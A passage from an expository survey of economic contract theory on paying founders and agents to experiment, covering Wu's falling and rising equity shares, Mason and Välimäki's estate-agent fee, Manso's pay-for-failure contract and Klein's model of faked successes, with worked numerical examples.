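That changes how long she wants him to work. With a known ability of 20% and δ of 0.9, she keeps 0.195 if he works five periods and 0.187 if he works four. If the deadline allowed a sixth period, it would add 0.0115 to the project's expected value but 0.0121 to what the founder keeps, because it would raise his share in all the earlier periods. She would therefore stop after five periods, although ten would be efficient.

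### Easy and hard problems

Wu also finds a rising share for an agent who pays no fee, in a model where the project can always succeed. The founder has one approach, which everyone knows is valid, but nobody knows whether the problem is easy, so that success comes quickly, or hard, so that it comes slowly. Time runs continuously, and the founder chooses how hard to work at each moment. The investor has no doubts about the founder's ability and commits to a share for every date.

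In Wu's Proposition 8, the best share never falls while the founder is working. If the two speeds differ and effort is costly, the share strictly rises until he stops, if he ever does. Pessimism is again the reason. The longer he works without success, the more likely it is that the problem is hard, and the less a moment's effort is worth to him.

The formula is the continuous version of the rule above. The momentary share is the share that would just repay the founder's effort if only that moment counted, and it equals the cost of effort divided by the expected rate of success. The contract's share at any time is a discounted average of the momentary shares from then on. Suppose that success arrives at a rate of 0.3 per period on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one, that both are equally likely at first, and that effort costs 0.02 per period. The investor never wants the founder to stop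 in this example, and the momentary share starts at 10% and climbs towards 20%. If both parties discount at a rate of 10% per period, the contract's share starts at 14.7%, reaches 18.5% after ten periods without success, and approaches 20%.

After repeated failure, the agent in Halac and colleagues' model comes to doubt that the project can succeed at all, while the founder in Wu's only expects a longer wait. The share rises in both cases, so the result does not depend on the possibility that the project is worthless. It does depend on effort being the founder's only choice. Wu uses the result as a benchmark for a model in which the founder also decides how many approaches to open, and there the investor has a reason to lower the founder's share over time.

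## The case for a falling share when early exploration has lasting value

The founder in Wu's main model is always willing to work and puts in one unit of effort per period under any contract. His only cost is that of opening new approaches, and he bears it alone. The investor cannot see how many he has opened, so she cannot pay him for opening them.

Suppose for now that everyone knows how hard the problem is. Failure then lowers the founder's opinion of the approaches he has tried, but not of the problem itself, so a new approach looks as promising after ten periods as it did at the start. Wu finds that without the pessimism that made the share rise in the previous section, the investor should lower the share over time.

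### Batches of approaches

Wu first considers the case where the founder opens approaches one at a time. The founder works on each approach until he doubts it enough to justify the cost of opening another, then abandons it for good. He puts the same amount of effort into each approach before moving on. That amount is larger if new approaches are expensive to open, and smaller if a valid approach tends to succeed quickly.

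Contracts are hard to analyze in that form because the chance of success jumps whenever the founder starts a new approach. Wu therefore assumes a very large number of approaches, each requiring little effort and unlikely to work, and proves that the founder's best search in the first version converges to his best search in this one. Breadth, x, can then take any value. After t periods, the founder has spread t units of effort evenly over the approaches he has opened, so his depth is t/x.

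It helps to think of one unit of breadth as a batch of small approaches. Opening a batch costs c. A batch contains ν₀ valid approaches on average, and a valid approach that has received effort d has succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−λd), where λ measures how fast valid approaches succeed. If the number of valid approaches is random in the standard way (a Poisson distribution), the probability that the founder has succeeded by time t is

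F(x, t) = 1 − exp(−ν₀·x·(1 − e^(−λt/x)))

In one of Wu's numerical examples, success is worth 1, c is 0.5, ν₀ is 0.85 and λ is 1. The discount rate r is also 1, which makes a period long, since a dollar one period away is worth only 37 cents today. Suppose the founder has worked for two periods. The probability that he has succeeded is 34% if he opened half a batch, with a depth of 4, and 52% if he opened a whole batch, with a depth of 2. The wider search makes success more likely for the same effort, but it costs him 0.25 more.

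### A smaller share makes new approaches dearer

A founder who owned the whole project would open approaches at a steady pace and keep his depth constant at the value of d that solves

r·ν₀·(1 − e^(−λd) − λd·e^(−λd)) = r·c + c·ν₀·λ·e^(−λd)

The left side is what he gains by opening a little more breadth now, because success tends to come sooner. The right side is what he gains by waiting, because he saves the interest on c and may never have to pay c if his existing approaches succeed first. With Wu's numbers, the two sides are equal at a depth of 2.19.

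With a share s, the agent still bears the full cost c of each batch but receives only s when he succeeds. Dividing both amounts by s does not change his preferences, so he behaves like a full owner who pays c/s per batch. At a 75% share, he treats a batch that costs 0.50 as if it cost 0.67, and he puts 3.09 units of effort into each approach instead of 2.19.

| Founder's share | Cost of a batch, as he weighs it | Effort per approach | Average wait for success | Investor's expected profit |
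|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.19 | 2.9 periods | 0 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 3.09 | 3.8 periods | 0.052 |
| 66% | 0.76 | 3.96 | 4.8 periods | 0.059 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 5.99 | 7.1 periods | 0.050 |

Wu's Proposition 5 states the general result that a larger constant share makes the founder's search broader at every date. Because the investor always keeps some of the revenue, he always searches too narrowly. In the example, the constant share that earns her the most is 66%, which gives her 0.059. She could sell the whole project to the founder for 0.087 if he had the money, but Wu's assumption of limited liability rules this out.

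The agent won't open a batch for any share below c/ν₀, which is 58.8% here. A batch contains 0.85 valid approaches on average, so even if they all succeeded at once, he could expect at most 0.85 times his share. At a share of 58.8%, that equals the 0.50 he pays to open the batch.

### More later means less hurry now

Even under a constant share, the founder chooses when to open the next approach as well as how many to open. If he opens one now rather than a moment later, he may succeed a moment sooner. With a constant share, succeeding sooner gains him the interest on that share, r·s per unit of time. But if his share is rising, succeeding sooner also means collecting a smaller share, and he must subtract that loss from the interest.

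His reason to hurry is therefore r·s minus the speed at which the share is rising. The costs of hurrying are the ones he faced as an owner, the interest on c and the chance that he would never have had to pay it. Setting the two equal gives

s − (speed of rise)/r = I(x, t)

where

I(x, t) = c·(r·(1 − F) + F_t)/(r·F_x)

F_t and F_x are the rates at which the probability of success grows with time and with breadth. I, which Wu calls the incentive cost, is the constant share that would have led the founder to breadth x by time t. It equals 100% on the efficient path. When everyone knows the difficulty, I depends only on depth, so the table above can also be read from right to left. A depth of 3.96 requires an incentive cost of 66%, and a depth of 3.09 requires 75%.

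With r equal to 1, a 66% share that is rising by five points per period motivates the founder only as much as a constant 61% share, while a 66% share that is falling by five points per period motivates him as much as a constant 71% share. If the 66% share is rising by more than about seven points per period, the equivalent constant share is below the 58.8% floor, so he opens no new approaches for the time being but keeps working full time on the ones he has.

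Wu describes a falling share as time pressure. It makes success more urgent for the founder without changing the cost of opening a new approach. Greater impatience also makes him more eager to put off that cost, so when he opens approaches one at a time, it can make him either quicker or slower to try something new.

### Who collects a late incentive

The equation can be solved for the share. The result, in Wu's Theorem 3, is

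s(t) = ∫ r·e^(−r(u − t))·I(u) du, over all dates u from t onwards

The share at any date is the discounted average of the incentive costs from that date on. The single-approach model in the previous section had a rule of the same form, but here the investor chooses at each date whether to accept a higher incentive cost in return for more exploration.

Suppose she wants the founder to search more broadly in period 10. She has to raise the incentive cost for that period, and by the share rule this also raises his share at every earlier date. If he succeeds in period 3, he collects part of an incentive meant for period 10. If he reaches period 10 without success, she has paid nothing for that incentive so far, and it no longer affects his share.

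So the investor pays for the incentive at date t exactly when the founder has succeeded by then, which happens with probability F. On the same projects she also receives the value of success, which is 1. Her expected profit is therefore the discounted average, over all dates, of

F(x, t)·(1 − I(x, t))

Theorem 3 implies that she should choose the breadth that maximizes this product at each date separately. The share rule then gives the contract that leads the founder to choose that breadth. At any date, more breadth raises the first factor, because he is more likely to have succeeded, and lowers the second, because she has to give him more.

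The balance between these effects shifts over time. In the example, the founder has succeeded by the end of period 2 in about a third of cases, so a stronger incentive then costs her something in those cases. By the end of period 10 he has succeeded in 82% of cases, and she would be paying for the late incentive in nearly all of them. The incentive could also help in fewer cases, because few remain unsolved.

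Additional approaches also have more time to produce a success if the founder opens them early. An approach opened in period 1 remains available in every later period, and he can work on it for free. According to Wu, this lasting value is why the investor rewards him most at the start, when another approach can still bring forward a success that would otherwise come much later.

### How far the share falls

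According to Wu's Proposition 7, the best contract gives the founder a share that falls strictly over time and approaches c/ν₀, the smallest share at which he would open anything. His search is narrower than the efficient one throughout. For the example, the two formulas of Theorem 3 give the following contract:

| Periods without success | Chance of getting that far | Effort per approach | Incentive cost | Founder's share |
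|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.77 | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 66% | 3.99 | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.33 | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 4.88 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.89 | 60.1% | 60.0% |

The share starts slightly above 66%, the best constant share, and drops below it before the first period ends. Until just before the end of the second period, the founder has opened more approaches in total than he would have under the constant share. After that he has opened fewer, and by period 20 the total is about a third lower.

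Proposition 7 compares this contract with the case where the investor cannot commit to future shares and so offers the same share at every date (66% in this example). As time passes without success, the founder's breadth under the falling share shrinks toward zero as a fraction of his breadth under the constant share. After a long search, an investor who can commit therefore gets less exploration than one who cannot. She accepts this because she set the terms at the start, when she expected most successes to come early.

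By the formulas above, letting the share vary raises the investor's profit by only about 0.2% over the best constant share. The gain is larger when both parties are more patient, but it is still only about 1.5% with a discount rate of 0.1 instead of 1. Even small costs of negotiating or explaining a varying share could outweigh this gain.

### The estate agent's fee

In Bergemann and Hege's model, the share falls because success ends the founder's income. Wu points out that the founder in his model has no such income. This founder gives up only the chance of a better share later by succeeding today, so under a constant share he wants success as soon as the investor does.

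A closer comparison is *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping* (Mason and Välimäki, 2011), which studies contracts like the one between a homeowner and an estate agent who is paid a fee only when the house is sold. The agent chooses how hard to work, and each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Nobody learns anything from a week without a buyer, and this week's effort doesn't affect the chance of a sale next week. The fee nevertheless falls over time when the owner can commit to it.

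The estate agent increases his effort until any more would outweigh his gain from selling now, which is the fee minus the value of being able to try again later. A generous fee next month makes trying again more valuable, so he works less today. Mason and Välimäki show that the owner can improve on the best constant fee by raising it briefly. A temporary rise motivates the agent more than a permanent one because it doesn't make trying again later more valuable. The best schedule extends this logic, and both the fee and the effort decline over time. They fall to zero if the owner and the agent are equally patient, and level off above zero if the owner is more patient. The published version, *Getting It Done* (Mason and Välimäki, 2015), has the same declining fee.

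So a share can fall even without lasting value, diverted money or learning. The estate agent and Wu's founder can both work slightly less, so the principal can let them slacken at late dates and in return pay less for success at all the earlier ones. The founder in the previous section could only work or rest, so the investor could not save money by asking for slightly less work, and without pessimism his share stayed constant.

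Lasting value does change what the principal gives up when she lets the agent slacken. The house stays unsold if the estate agent stops trying, but Wu's founder still works full time on the approaches he has already opened after he stops opening new ones, and one of them may yet succeed. The founder's share levels off at c/ν₀, while the estate agent's fee can go to zero, because the estate agent can always supply a very small effort, whereas the founder can't open a batch with only a little effort.

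### Why employees are often paid late

Wu contrasts his result with older theories of long-term contracts, which are known for the opposite advice. He points to the models of William Rogerson (1985), Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava (1987), and Yuliy Sannikov. By his account, the principal in these models can commit to a contract and uses that ability to delay rewards. Wu attributes the difference to how long the agent's effort has an effect. In the older models, effort raises output only in the period in which the agent makes it, whereas the exploration by Wu's founder keeps raising the chance of success until the search ends.

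Another difference is that the agent in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007) is an employee who produces output continuously and dislikes risk. His expected payoff from the rest of the contract rises and falls with his output until he retires, quits, or is replaced or promoted, so a promise of later pay can motivate him now.

Wu's founder can collect a late reward only if he has not already succeeded, so raising his share next year would reward him for failing this year. The same is true of the estate agent, and Mason and Välimäki attribute the steady decline in their agent's prospects directly to the job ending when the project is completed. Having only one prize to win is therefore a reason to favor early rewards, even if exploration has no lasting effect.

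The older models also differ on when incentives come. Mason and Välimäki note that the agent's prospects in Sannikov's models can drift up or down, so incentives may come late or early. In Rogerson's model, the agent would save part of his early pay if the contract let him, so it is hard to describe him as simply being paid late. It is safer to compare kinds of work. Late rewards can be useful when good results today can earn a continuing employee more later, but they tend to slow the search when one success ends it.

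### Deadlines and unequal ideas

The falling share is the best contract only within a limited class. Theorem 3 and Proposition 7 cover contracts under which the founder never stops opening new approaches, even temporarily, and never opens them so fast that his effort per approach falls. Wu calls such responses interior.

The theorem therefore does not cover deadlines. If the investor promised a constant share for six periods and nothing afterwards, the founder might well stop opening approaches before the end, because he would have too little time left to work on them. He might also concentrate on some approaches and neglect others, and then one number for depth would no longer describe his search. Wu acknowledges that deadlines are very plausible and that a full treatment would need a richer model. Since a deadline is an extreme way of rewarding early success, it could be better than a gradual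 decline, and the theorem cannot rule that out.

Proposition 7 also assumes that a best contract of this kind exists. Theorem 3 gives a way to check this assumption by computing the best breadth for each date and seeing whether a founder could follow that path. The example passes this check because breadth and depth both rise throughout. Other combinations of costs and discount rates need their own check.

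Wu also assumes that all approaches are equally promising until the founder tries them. This assumption matters more in practice, because most people start with their best idea. Wu shows that a founder with unequal ideas would begin with the most promising and take longer to start each new one as the quality of the rest declined, but he does not work out a contract for this case. The investor would have to offer more for each further idea, much as she does when failure makes the founder pessimistic, which might slow or even reverse the fall in the share.

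## When the share should rise and fall: learning how hard the problem is

So far, the founder who searches among approaches has known how hard his problem is, but in Wu's full model he does not. As in Wu's single-approach model, a valid approach succeeds more slowly if the problem is hard. A flawed approach never succeeds. The founder and the investor start with the same probability h that the problem is hard.

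A failure is now ambiguous. The founder may have picked a bad approach, in which case he should try another, or the problem may be hard and he may have given up on a good approach too soon.

### Why a second failure helps the first approach

One of Wu's examples returns to the version in which the founder opens approaches one at a time. Each approach is valid with probability 75%, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per period if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. Opening an approach costs 0.1, and the discount rate is 1.

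The founder works on approach 1 until time 1.06 without success. By Bayes' rule, his belief that the approach is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and his belief that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. He then starts approach 2 and gives it the same effort, again without success. His belief that the problem is hard rises to 69%. His belief that approach 1 is valid also rises, to 43%, although he has done no more work on it.

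A valid approach has a 35% chance of producing no success in 1.06 periods of effort if the problem is hard, but only a 12% chance if it is easy. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure is weaker evidence against approach 1.

Approach 1 has become more attractive only relative to an untried approach. Wu notes that approach 1's expected rate of success always falls while the founder works on something else, because the founder comes to expect even a valid approach to be slower. In the example, it falls from 0.518 to 0.516 per period. The expected rate of an untried approach falls further, from 1.05 to 0.98, and the founder would have to pay 0.1 to open one.

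So he goes back, and from time 2.12 to 2.25 he divides his effort equally between the two approaches before opening approach 3. If we continue the calculation, he works on approach 3 alone until about 3.4, then on all three until about 3.6, and then opens a fourth.

### Thresholds that rise

Wu's Theorem 1 proves that this pattern is optimal whenever a hard problem can be solved at all. The founder always works on whichever approaches have received the least effort, dividing his time equally if there are several. With n approaches open, he opens another when each has received an amount of effort K that solves

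(1 − h)·S_E(K)ⁿ·φ_E(K) + h·S_H(K)ⁿ·φ_H(K) = 0

If there are several solutions, the agent uses the smallest. S_E(K) and S_H(K) are the probabilities that an approach has not succeeded after effort K on an easy and a hard problem, respectively. φ_E(K) and φ_H(K) measure what he would gain in each case by working a little longer on his existing approaches before opening the next.

In the example, a founder who knew the problem was easy would move on after 0.79 units of effort, and one who knew it was hard would move on after 1.53. Between these two values, φ_E is negative and φ_H is positive, so a founder who doesn't know which it is weighs the loss from staying too long on an easy problem against the loss from leaving too early on a hard one. Each failed approach makes the hard case more likely, so the threshold rises with every approach he opens, from 1.06 to about 1.13 and then 1.21.

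The proof compares the founder's plan with slightly altered plans that swap small amounts of effort between approaches. Of the approaches he has opened, the least tried is the most likely to be valid whether the problem is easy or hard, so he can rank them without knowing how hard the problem is. Wu extends the theorem to problems in which each approach has its own rate of success, drawn from a better distribution if the problem is easy. The extension assumes that a founder who knew the problem was hard would be more patient with each approach.

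Returning to an old idea is only weak evidence that someone is learning how hard the problem is. Wu points out that a founder who already knew how hard it was would also return to old ideas if his ideas differed in quality, because his remaining ideas get worse. In a model by Carnehl and Schneider (2023), a deadline is enough to make the agent return to his first approach.

### Why the usual index rule fails

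If the founder knew how hard the problem was, he could use a Gittins index, which scores each approach using only its own history. He would always choose the approach with the highest score. Wu uses this rule to prove that a founder who knows the difficulty never returns to an approach he has left.

The rule assumes that only the option the agent tries can change, as *When and Where To Submit A Paper* (2024) explains. Problems without this assumption are called restless bandits and are computationally hard in general. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that when beliefs about the options are correlated, the index theorem no longer holds and no index rule is best in every case. Wu's approaches are restless in this sense, because work on approach 2 changes the founder's belief about approach 1.

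In *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019), an index rule is still optimal even though the searcher can look for further products as well as inspect those he already knows. The possibility of finding new options therefore does not by itself cause the failure.

Part of the rule still holds in Wu's model, since the founder can rank the approaches he has opened by their own histories. He can't do the same for a new approach, because its value depends on how much effort all the others have received. There is also no fixed belief at which he should open one. In another of Wu's plotted examples, each time the founder opens an approach, he is more pessimistic than the last time about both his old approaches and the problem. *The Gittins Index* (2025) surveys applications in which the rule performs very well without being optimal, but Wu does not calculate how much the founder would lose by using the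 rule.

### Which beliefs settle

The founder eventually learns how hard the problem is only if he keeps opening approaches.

Suppose that he stays with approach 1 forever. In the example, his belief that the problem is hard peaks at 60% after 1.10 periods, then falls to 57% after two periods and 51% after four, approaching the original 50%. It returns toward 50% because he becomes almost certain that the approach is flawed, and a flawed approach fails in the same way on easy and hard problems. The same happens with any fixed set of approaches. His belief in each of them falls to zero, and his belief about difficulty returns to its starting value.

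The agent was willing to open an approach at his original belief, so this drift eventually makes him willing to open another. Wu proves that the agent never stops for good, even if progress on a hard problem is so slow that he would refuse to start one he knew to be hard.

If a hard problem is impossible to solve, the evidence from failure does not fade. Even a valid approach to a hard problem would fail forever, so one approach that failed forever would raise the founder's belief that the problem is hard from 50% to 80%. Wu proves that in this case there is a maximum number of approaches the founder will open. The founder then keeps working on those he has, since he loses nothing by working.

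A founder who owns the whole project and keeps opening approaches learns how hard the problem is if he keeps failing. In the version with batches of small approaches, he becomes almost certain that the problem is hard, and his effort per approach rises over time towards the amount he would choose if he knew it was.

### When a hard problem is impossible

With the investor back in the model, the founder's share at each date is still a discounted average of later incentive costs, but those costs now depend on what the founder believes about the problem.

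If a hard problem is impossible, a founder who has opened x batches by time t believes that it is impossible with probability

h/(h + (1 − h)·exp(−ν₀·x·(1 − e^(−λt/x))))

where λ is the rate for an easy problem and ν₀ is again the average number of valid approaches per batch. This probability rises with x, so of two founders who have worked equally long without success, the one who has explored more is the more pessimistic. With λ at 3, ν₀ at 0.9 and h at 30%, a founder who has opened half a batch by the end of the second period puts the chance that the problem is impossible at 40%. Had he opened a whole batch, he would put it at 51%.

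The more the investor gets the agent to explore, the larger the share she has to offer him to try the next approach. She may still want him to try it, because he alone bears the cost. A rising share makes him less eager to succeed now, so she has to compensate with a higher share throughout.

Wu plots the contract for these values of λ and ν₀, with a batch costing 0.3, a discount rate of 1, and several values of h. When h is 30%, the share is larger for later successes. The formulas of Theorem 3 give the following shares:

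| Initial belief that the problem is impossible | Share at the start | Share after one period | Share in the long run | Long-run belief that it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 41% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 49% | 48% | 49% | 32% |
| 30% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 48% |

At 0%, there is nothing to learn about the problem, and the share falls throughout. At 10%, the share dips by less than a point and then recovers. At 30%, it rises throughout.

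The long-run share is c/ν₀ divided by the probability that the problem can be solved. If the founder were sure that it could be solved, the share would again be c/ν₀, or one third. In the last row, the probability is 0.52, so the share is 0.333/0.52, or 64%. Like the one-period share, the long-run share is higher when the founder has more doubt.

Even endless failure leaves this founder about evenly split on whether the problem is impossible. Under the contract in the last row, he never opens more than 0.86 of a batch, and so few approaches have a 46% chance of including no valid one. His belief settles before he knows the answer because he has almost stopped exploring and gets little new evidence.

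The evidence that the share rises in this case comes from examples. Wu proves the formulas behind them, but does not prove how high the probability of an impossible problem must be before the share rises.

### When a hard problem is only slow

The share can change direction more than once if a hard problem can be solved, but slowly. Wu plots an example with the same costs in which a hard problem is solved at a rate of 0.05 instead of 3, and the founder is at first 95% sure that the problem is easy. The share initially falls, much as it would if everyone knew the problem was easy. As failures mount, the founder begins to suspect that the problem is hard, and the investor raises the founder's share to keep him exploring. The share later falls again.

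The rise in the middle stage is sensitive to the parameters. With exactly these numbers, the formulas of Theorem 3 give a share that falls from 46% to 43% in the first three periods and then keeps falling very slowly, without rising. All three stages do appear when the hard problem is much slower. If its rate is 0.001 and its initial probability is 10%, the share falls from 49% to 48%, returns to 49%, and then declines over thousands of periods. The rise in that case adds less than one percentage point to the founder's share.

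Wu's Proposition 9 proves that if a hard problem can be solved at all, and an optimal contract exists within the class that Theorem 3 covers, the share approaches c/ν₀ from above over time. In both examples this limit is one third, whatever the founder believed at first.

The proof first shows that the founder's effort per approach must grow without limit. If it levelled off, he would have to keep opening approaches at a steady pace, and success by a late date would become almost certain. Late incentives would then cost the investor more than they earned her, as they did when everyone knew how hard the problem was, so she does better by letting his exploration slow down.

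Once each approach has received a lot of effort, a valid one would almost certainly have succeeded even if the problem were hard. The founder's reason to open another batch then depends only on how many valid approaches it is likely to contain, which is ν₀ on average whether the problem is easy or hard. His doubts about difficulty therefore no longer affect the share he needs. The proof works without establishing what he ends up believing about the problem.

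The limit may matter little in practice, because the share can take so long to reach it. In the example with a rate of 0.05, the formulas still give the founder about 38% after fifty periods without success. At a discount rate of 1, a prize that far away is worth almost nothing to either party when they sign the contract. The founder never completely stops opening new approaches under such a contract, but he opens them less and less often relative to the effort he puts into old ones.

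## Low pay early, high pay late: when the agent can fall back on a known method

In every contract so far, a success has shown that the founder did what the investor was paying for. This is no longer true if he has a familiar method that also produces results. Suppose he already sells a simple product, and the investor wants him to try a new one. If she pays for early sales, he can earn the money by selling the old product, and she would then learn nothing about the new one.

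Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out how to pay an agent who can fall back on a known method. The agent works for two periods, and a success in the first does not end the job. In each period he uses the known method, tries a new one, or idles, and the principal sees only whether he succeeds. The agent has limited liability, and neither party discounts the future.

In Manso's numerical example, the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of success at first, which rises to 70% after a success and falls to 13% after a failure. Even an idle agent succeeds 25% of the time by luck. Manso varies the effort that the new method takes, but we assume here that a period of work costs the founder 1 with either method.

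Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works, and otherwise going back to the known one. It produces 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86 successes on average, while using the known method twice produces 1, so exploring is not worthwhile over these two periods alone. Manso points out that it becomes more attractive when a team can use what one member discovers. Suppose the investor owns three other companies, each of which could use the new method once if it works for the founder. Each would gain 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.06 successes on average, for a total of 0.18, which exceeds the shortfall of 0.14.

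### Why a bigger bonus does not help

If the investor wants the founder to use the known method, she pays him 4 for each success. Working instead of idling raises his chance of success by 25 percentage points, so it raises his expected pay by 1, which just covers his effort. It does not matter when the success comes, and she could just as well offer him a new contract each period.

This contract will not make the agent explore. With a bonus of b per success, he expects 0.86b from exploring and b from the known method, for the same effort, so raising the bonus only widens the gap.

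### What the exploration contract has to prevent

Let p₀ be the chance of success if the agent idles, p₁ if he uses the known method, and p₂ if he tries the new one for the first time. After a success with the new method, its chance of success is p₂⁺. The known method takes effort c₁ and the new one takes c₂. The principal could tie pay to any result in either period, but Manso shows that she needs at most three payments: w_SS for two successes, w_F for a failure in the first period, and w_FS for a success after a failure.

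After a failure, the agent has to prefer the known method to idling:

(p₁ − p₀)·w_FS ≥ c₁

At the start, he has to prefer exploring to idling for one period and then using the known method:

(p₂p₂⁺ − p₀p₁)·w_SS − (p₂ − p₀)·(w_F + p₁·w_FS) ≥ c₂ + p₂(c₂ − c₁)

He also has to prefer exploring to using the known method twice:

(p₂p₂⁺ − p₁²)·w_SS + (p₁ − p₂)·(w_F + p₁·w_FS) ≥ (1 + p₂)(c₂ − c₁)

The agent's expected pay after an early failure is w_F + p₁·w_FS. This pay makes idling more tempting, because an idle agent fails more often than one who explores, but it makes the known method less tempting, because an agent who uses that method fails less often.

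In the example, the condition on recovery gives a w_FS of 4. The other two conditions become

0.085·w_SS − 0.05·w_F ≥ 1.1

0.2·w_F − 0.04·w_SS ≥ −0.4

If the investor paid nothing for an early failure, she would have to pay at least 12.9 for two successes to stop the founder idling, but no more than 10 to stop him using the known method. No payment can meet both conditions, so she pays 0.67 for an early failure and 13.33 for two successes.

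| Results in periods 1 and 2 | Chance if he explores | Chance with the known method twice | Chance if he idles, then uses the known method | Pay, known-method contract | Pay, exploration contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 21% | 25% | 12.5% | 8 | 13.33 |
| Success, failure | 9% | 25% | 12.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 35% | 25% | 37.5% | 4 | 4.67 |
| Failure, failure | 35% | 25% | 37.5% | 0 | 0.67 |

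Under the exploration contract, a founder who succeeds and then fails is paid less than one who fails twice, because a success followed by a failure most strongly suggests that he used the known method. For the same reason, the investor doesn't pay for the first success immediately. If he used the new method, he has a 70% chance of succeeding again, so she learns more about which method he used by waiting for the second result.

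The contract costs her 4.67 on average, compared with 4 for the known-method contract.

### How much depends on paying for failure

Manso calls exploration radical if an early failure is at least as strong evidence as two successes that the agent tried the new method rather than the known one. This means (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁) is at least p₂p₂⁺/p₁². In the example, these ratios are 1.4 and 0.84, so exploration is radical. When exploration is not radical, the principal pays more for two successes and nothing for an early failure. She also pays nothing for an early failure if the new method takes little enough effort, which in the example is less than 0.94 times the effort of the known one.

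The payment for failure depends on the investor's three other companies. Manso's conditions imply that if exploring produced more successes than the known method over the founder's own two periods, it would also be more likely to produce two in a row. The investor could then motivate exploration by paying only for two successes, unless the new method took more effort than the known one. Even then, she would pay for failure only if the known method succeeded more than half the time. The low pay for early success is more general because it holds whether or not exploration is radical.

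Manso also notes that she does not have to pay for the failure itself and can pay the extra amount in the second period instead. If she pays 5.33 instead of 4 for a success after a failure, the founder's prospects after an early failure are the same as if she had paid for the failure, and he gets nothing if he fails twice.

Keeping his job is also part of the agent's reward. After an early failure, the second period is worth 1 to him, because he expects 2 in pay for an effort of 1. If the investor planned to dismiss him for failing, she would have to raise the payment for failure from 0.67 to 1.67. Manso therefore sees severance pay and protection from dismissal as possible parts of a contract for innovation, along with stock options that managers can exercise only after several years.

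All of this relies on promises about the second period. If the investor could promise only the current period's pay, she could not get this founder to explore, because a bonus for success would lead him to use the known method and a bonus for failure would lead him to do no work.

### Does paying for failure invite idling?

An idle founder would collect the payment for failure 75% of the time instead of 70%, but his chance of the large payment for two successes would fall from 21% to 12.5%, which keeps him from idling. The payment for failure keeps him from using the known method. Each payment has to be larger because of the other, which is why w_SS is 13.33 and not 12.9.

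The agent also would not spoil a success to collect the 0.67 payment for failing. After succeeding with the new method, he can expect another 8.33 net of effort, compared with 1.67 (including that payment) after a failure.

A weakness of the model is that each period has only two possible results. Manso acknowledges that if the new method could produce an unusually large success in the first period, the best contract might reward it. He replies that large early successes are rare, so rewards for failure should be more common when the agent is risk-averse.

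### Successes the agent can fake

Klein attributes the payment for failure in Manso's model to how little the principal can observe. In Klein's model, time runs continuously and the principal can keep counting successes for as long as she likes, so she never has to pay for failure.

The agent can idle, fake a success using a known method, or investigate a hypothesis that may be false. The principal wants one genuine success but cannot tell it from a fake. In his 2011 version, Klein gives the example of a drug company that hires a scientist to find a commercially viable way of making a drug. The scientist already knows a way that is not commercially viable and could secretly use it to claim a breakthrough.

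Suppose that honest work succeeds at a rate of 0.3 per period if the hypothesis is true, and that faking succeeds at a rate of 0.2. If the agent's belief that the hypothesis is true has fallen to 30%, he expects honest work to succeed at a rate of only 0.09, so he would fake the first success however large the reward for it. In this example, no such reward can keep him honest once his belief falls to two thirds.

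So the principal pays only for a later success. Suppose the agent has to produce four more successes within one period of the first. If his first success was genuine, he knows that the hypothesis is true, and he is 4.7 times as likely to produce the four by honest work as by faking. If he faked it, he still gives the hypothesis a 30% chance. Honest work is then still the better choice, 1.4 times as likely to succeed as faking, but he will probably discover nothing.

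The prize is therefore worth only about 30% as much to him as to the honest agent. If it is worth w to an honest agent, honest work before the first success earns 0.3 × 0.3 × w, or 0.09w per period. Faking earns 0.2 × 0.3 × w, or 0.06w. The agent's doubts reduce both amounts by the same proportion, so honest work earns more whatever he believes.

The principal also has to end the project soon after the first success. Otherwise an agent who had faked that success could work honestly for a while, give up, and idle until the project ended.

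### When honesty is possible, and when it is not

A contract can keep the agent honest only if, when the hypothesis is true, honest work produces successes faster than faking does. If the rates were reversed, an agent who had already had a first success could fake for two thirds of the time, idle for the rest, and succeed as often as an honest agent. Before a first success, he could fake for even less of the time, in proportion to his belief that the hypothesis is true. He would earn as much as if he were honest and have free time as well. According to Klein, it is therefore impossible to motivate work on a risky project whose successes, even at best, are rarer than those of the easy alternative.

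If honest work is faster than faking, the option to fake costs the principal nothing. The agent would rather idle than fake, so she only has to pay him enough to keep him from idling, which she would have to do anyway. Without discounting, the value she promises him falls linearly with the date of the first success, like the founder's share in Bergemann and Hege's model. If he is very impatient, the promised value rises with that date. Klein's contract gives its high late pay for successes after the first, not for a first success that comes late.

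The principal still stops too early, because success ends the agent's chance to idle, just as it ended the founder's income in Bergemann and Hege's model. With the founder's original numbers, but with honest successes arriving at a rate of 0.2 per period, the project should run for eleven periods under Klein's formulas. The principal stops it after five, as she would even if faking were impossible.

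The principal could reach the efficient length of experimentation by replacing the agent, as in Bergemann and Hege's 1997 version, if she hired each agent for only a moment and each agent could see how much work his predecessors had done. Restoring efficient experimentation therefore requires both honest work that is fast enough and agents who are easy to replace.

The contract requires a very large prize. Even an agent who knows that the hypothesis is true has only about one chance in 3,800 of producing four successes in one period at a rate of 0.3, so the principal would have to offer a prize of about 3,800 to promise him a value of 1. Klein presents the contract to show what is possible in theory and does not expect such steep incentives in practice. If the agent were risk-averse, the possibility of faking would probably raise the principal's costs, and she might even pay him without any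 success. The argument also requires faking to take about as much effort as honest work, because if faking were much easier, the agent might prefer it to idling.

### Paying for failure when the agent also does the production

Private information gives the principal another reason to pay for failure if the agent who runs the experiments also carries out the project. *Learning from Failures* (Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov, 2020) models an agent who tests whether a product will be expensive to make, and then makes it. A test succeeds if it reveals that the cost is high, so a failed test is encouraging. Only the agent knows how good he is at testing.

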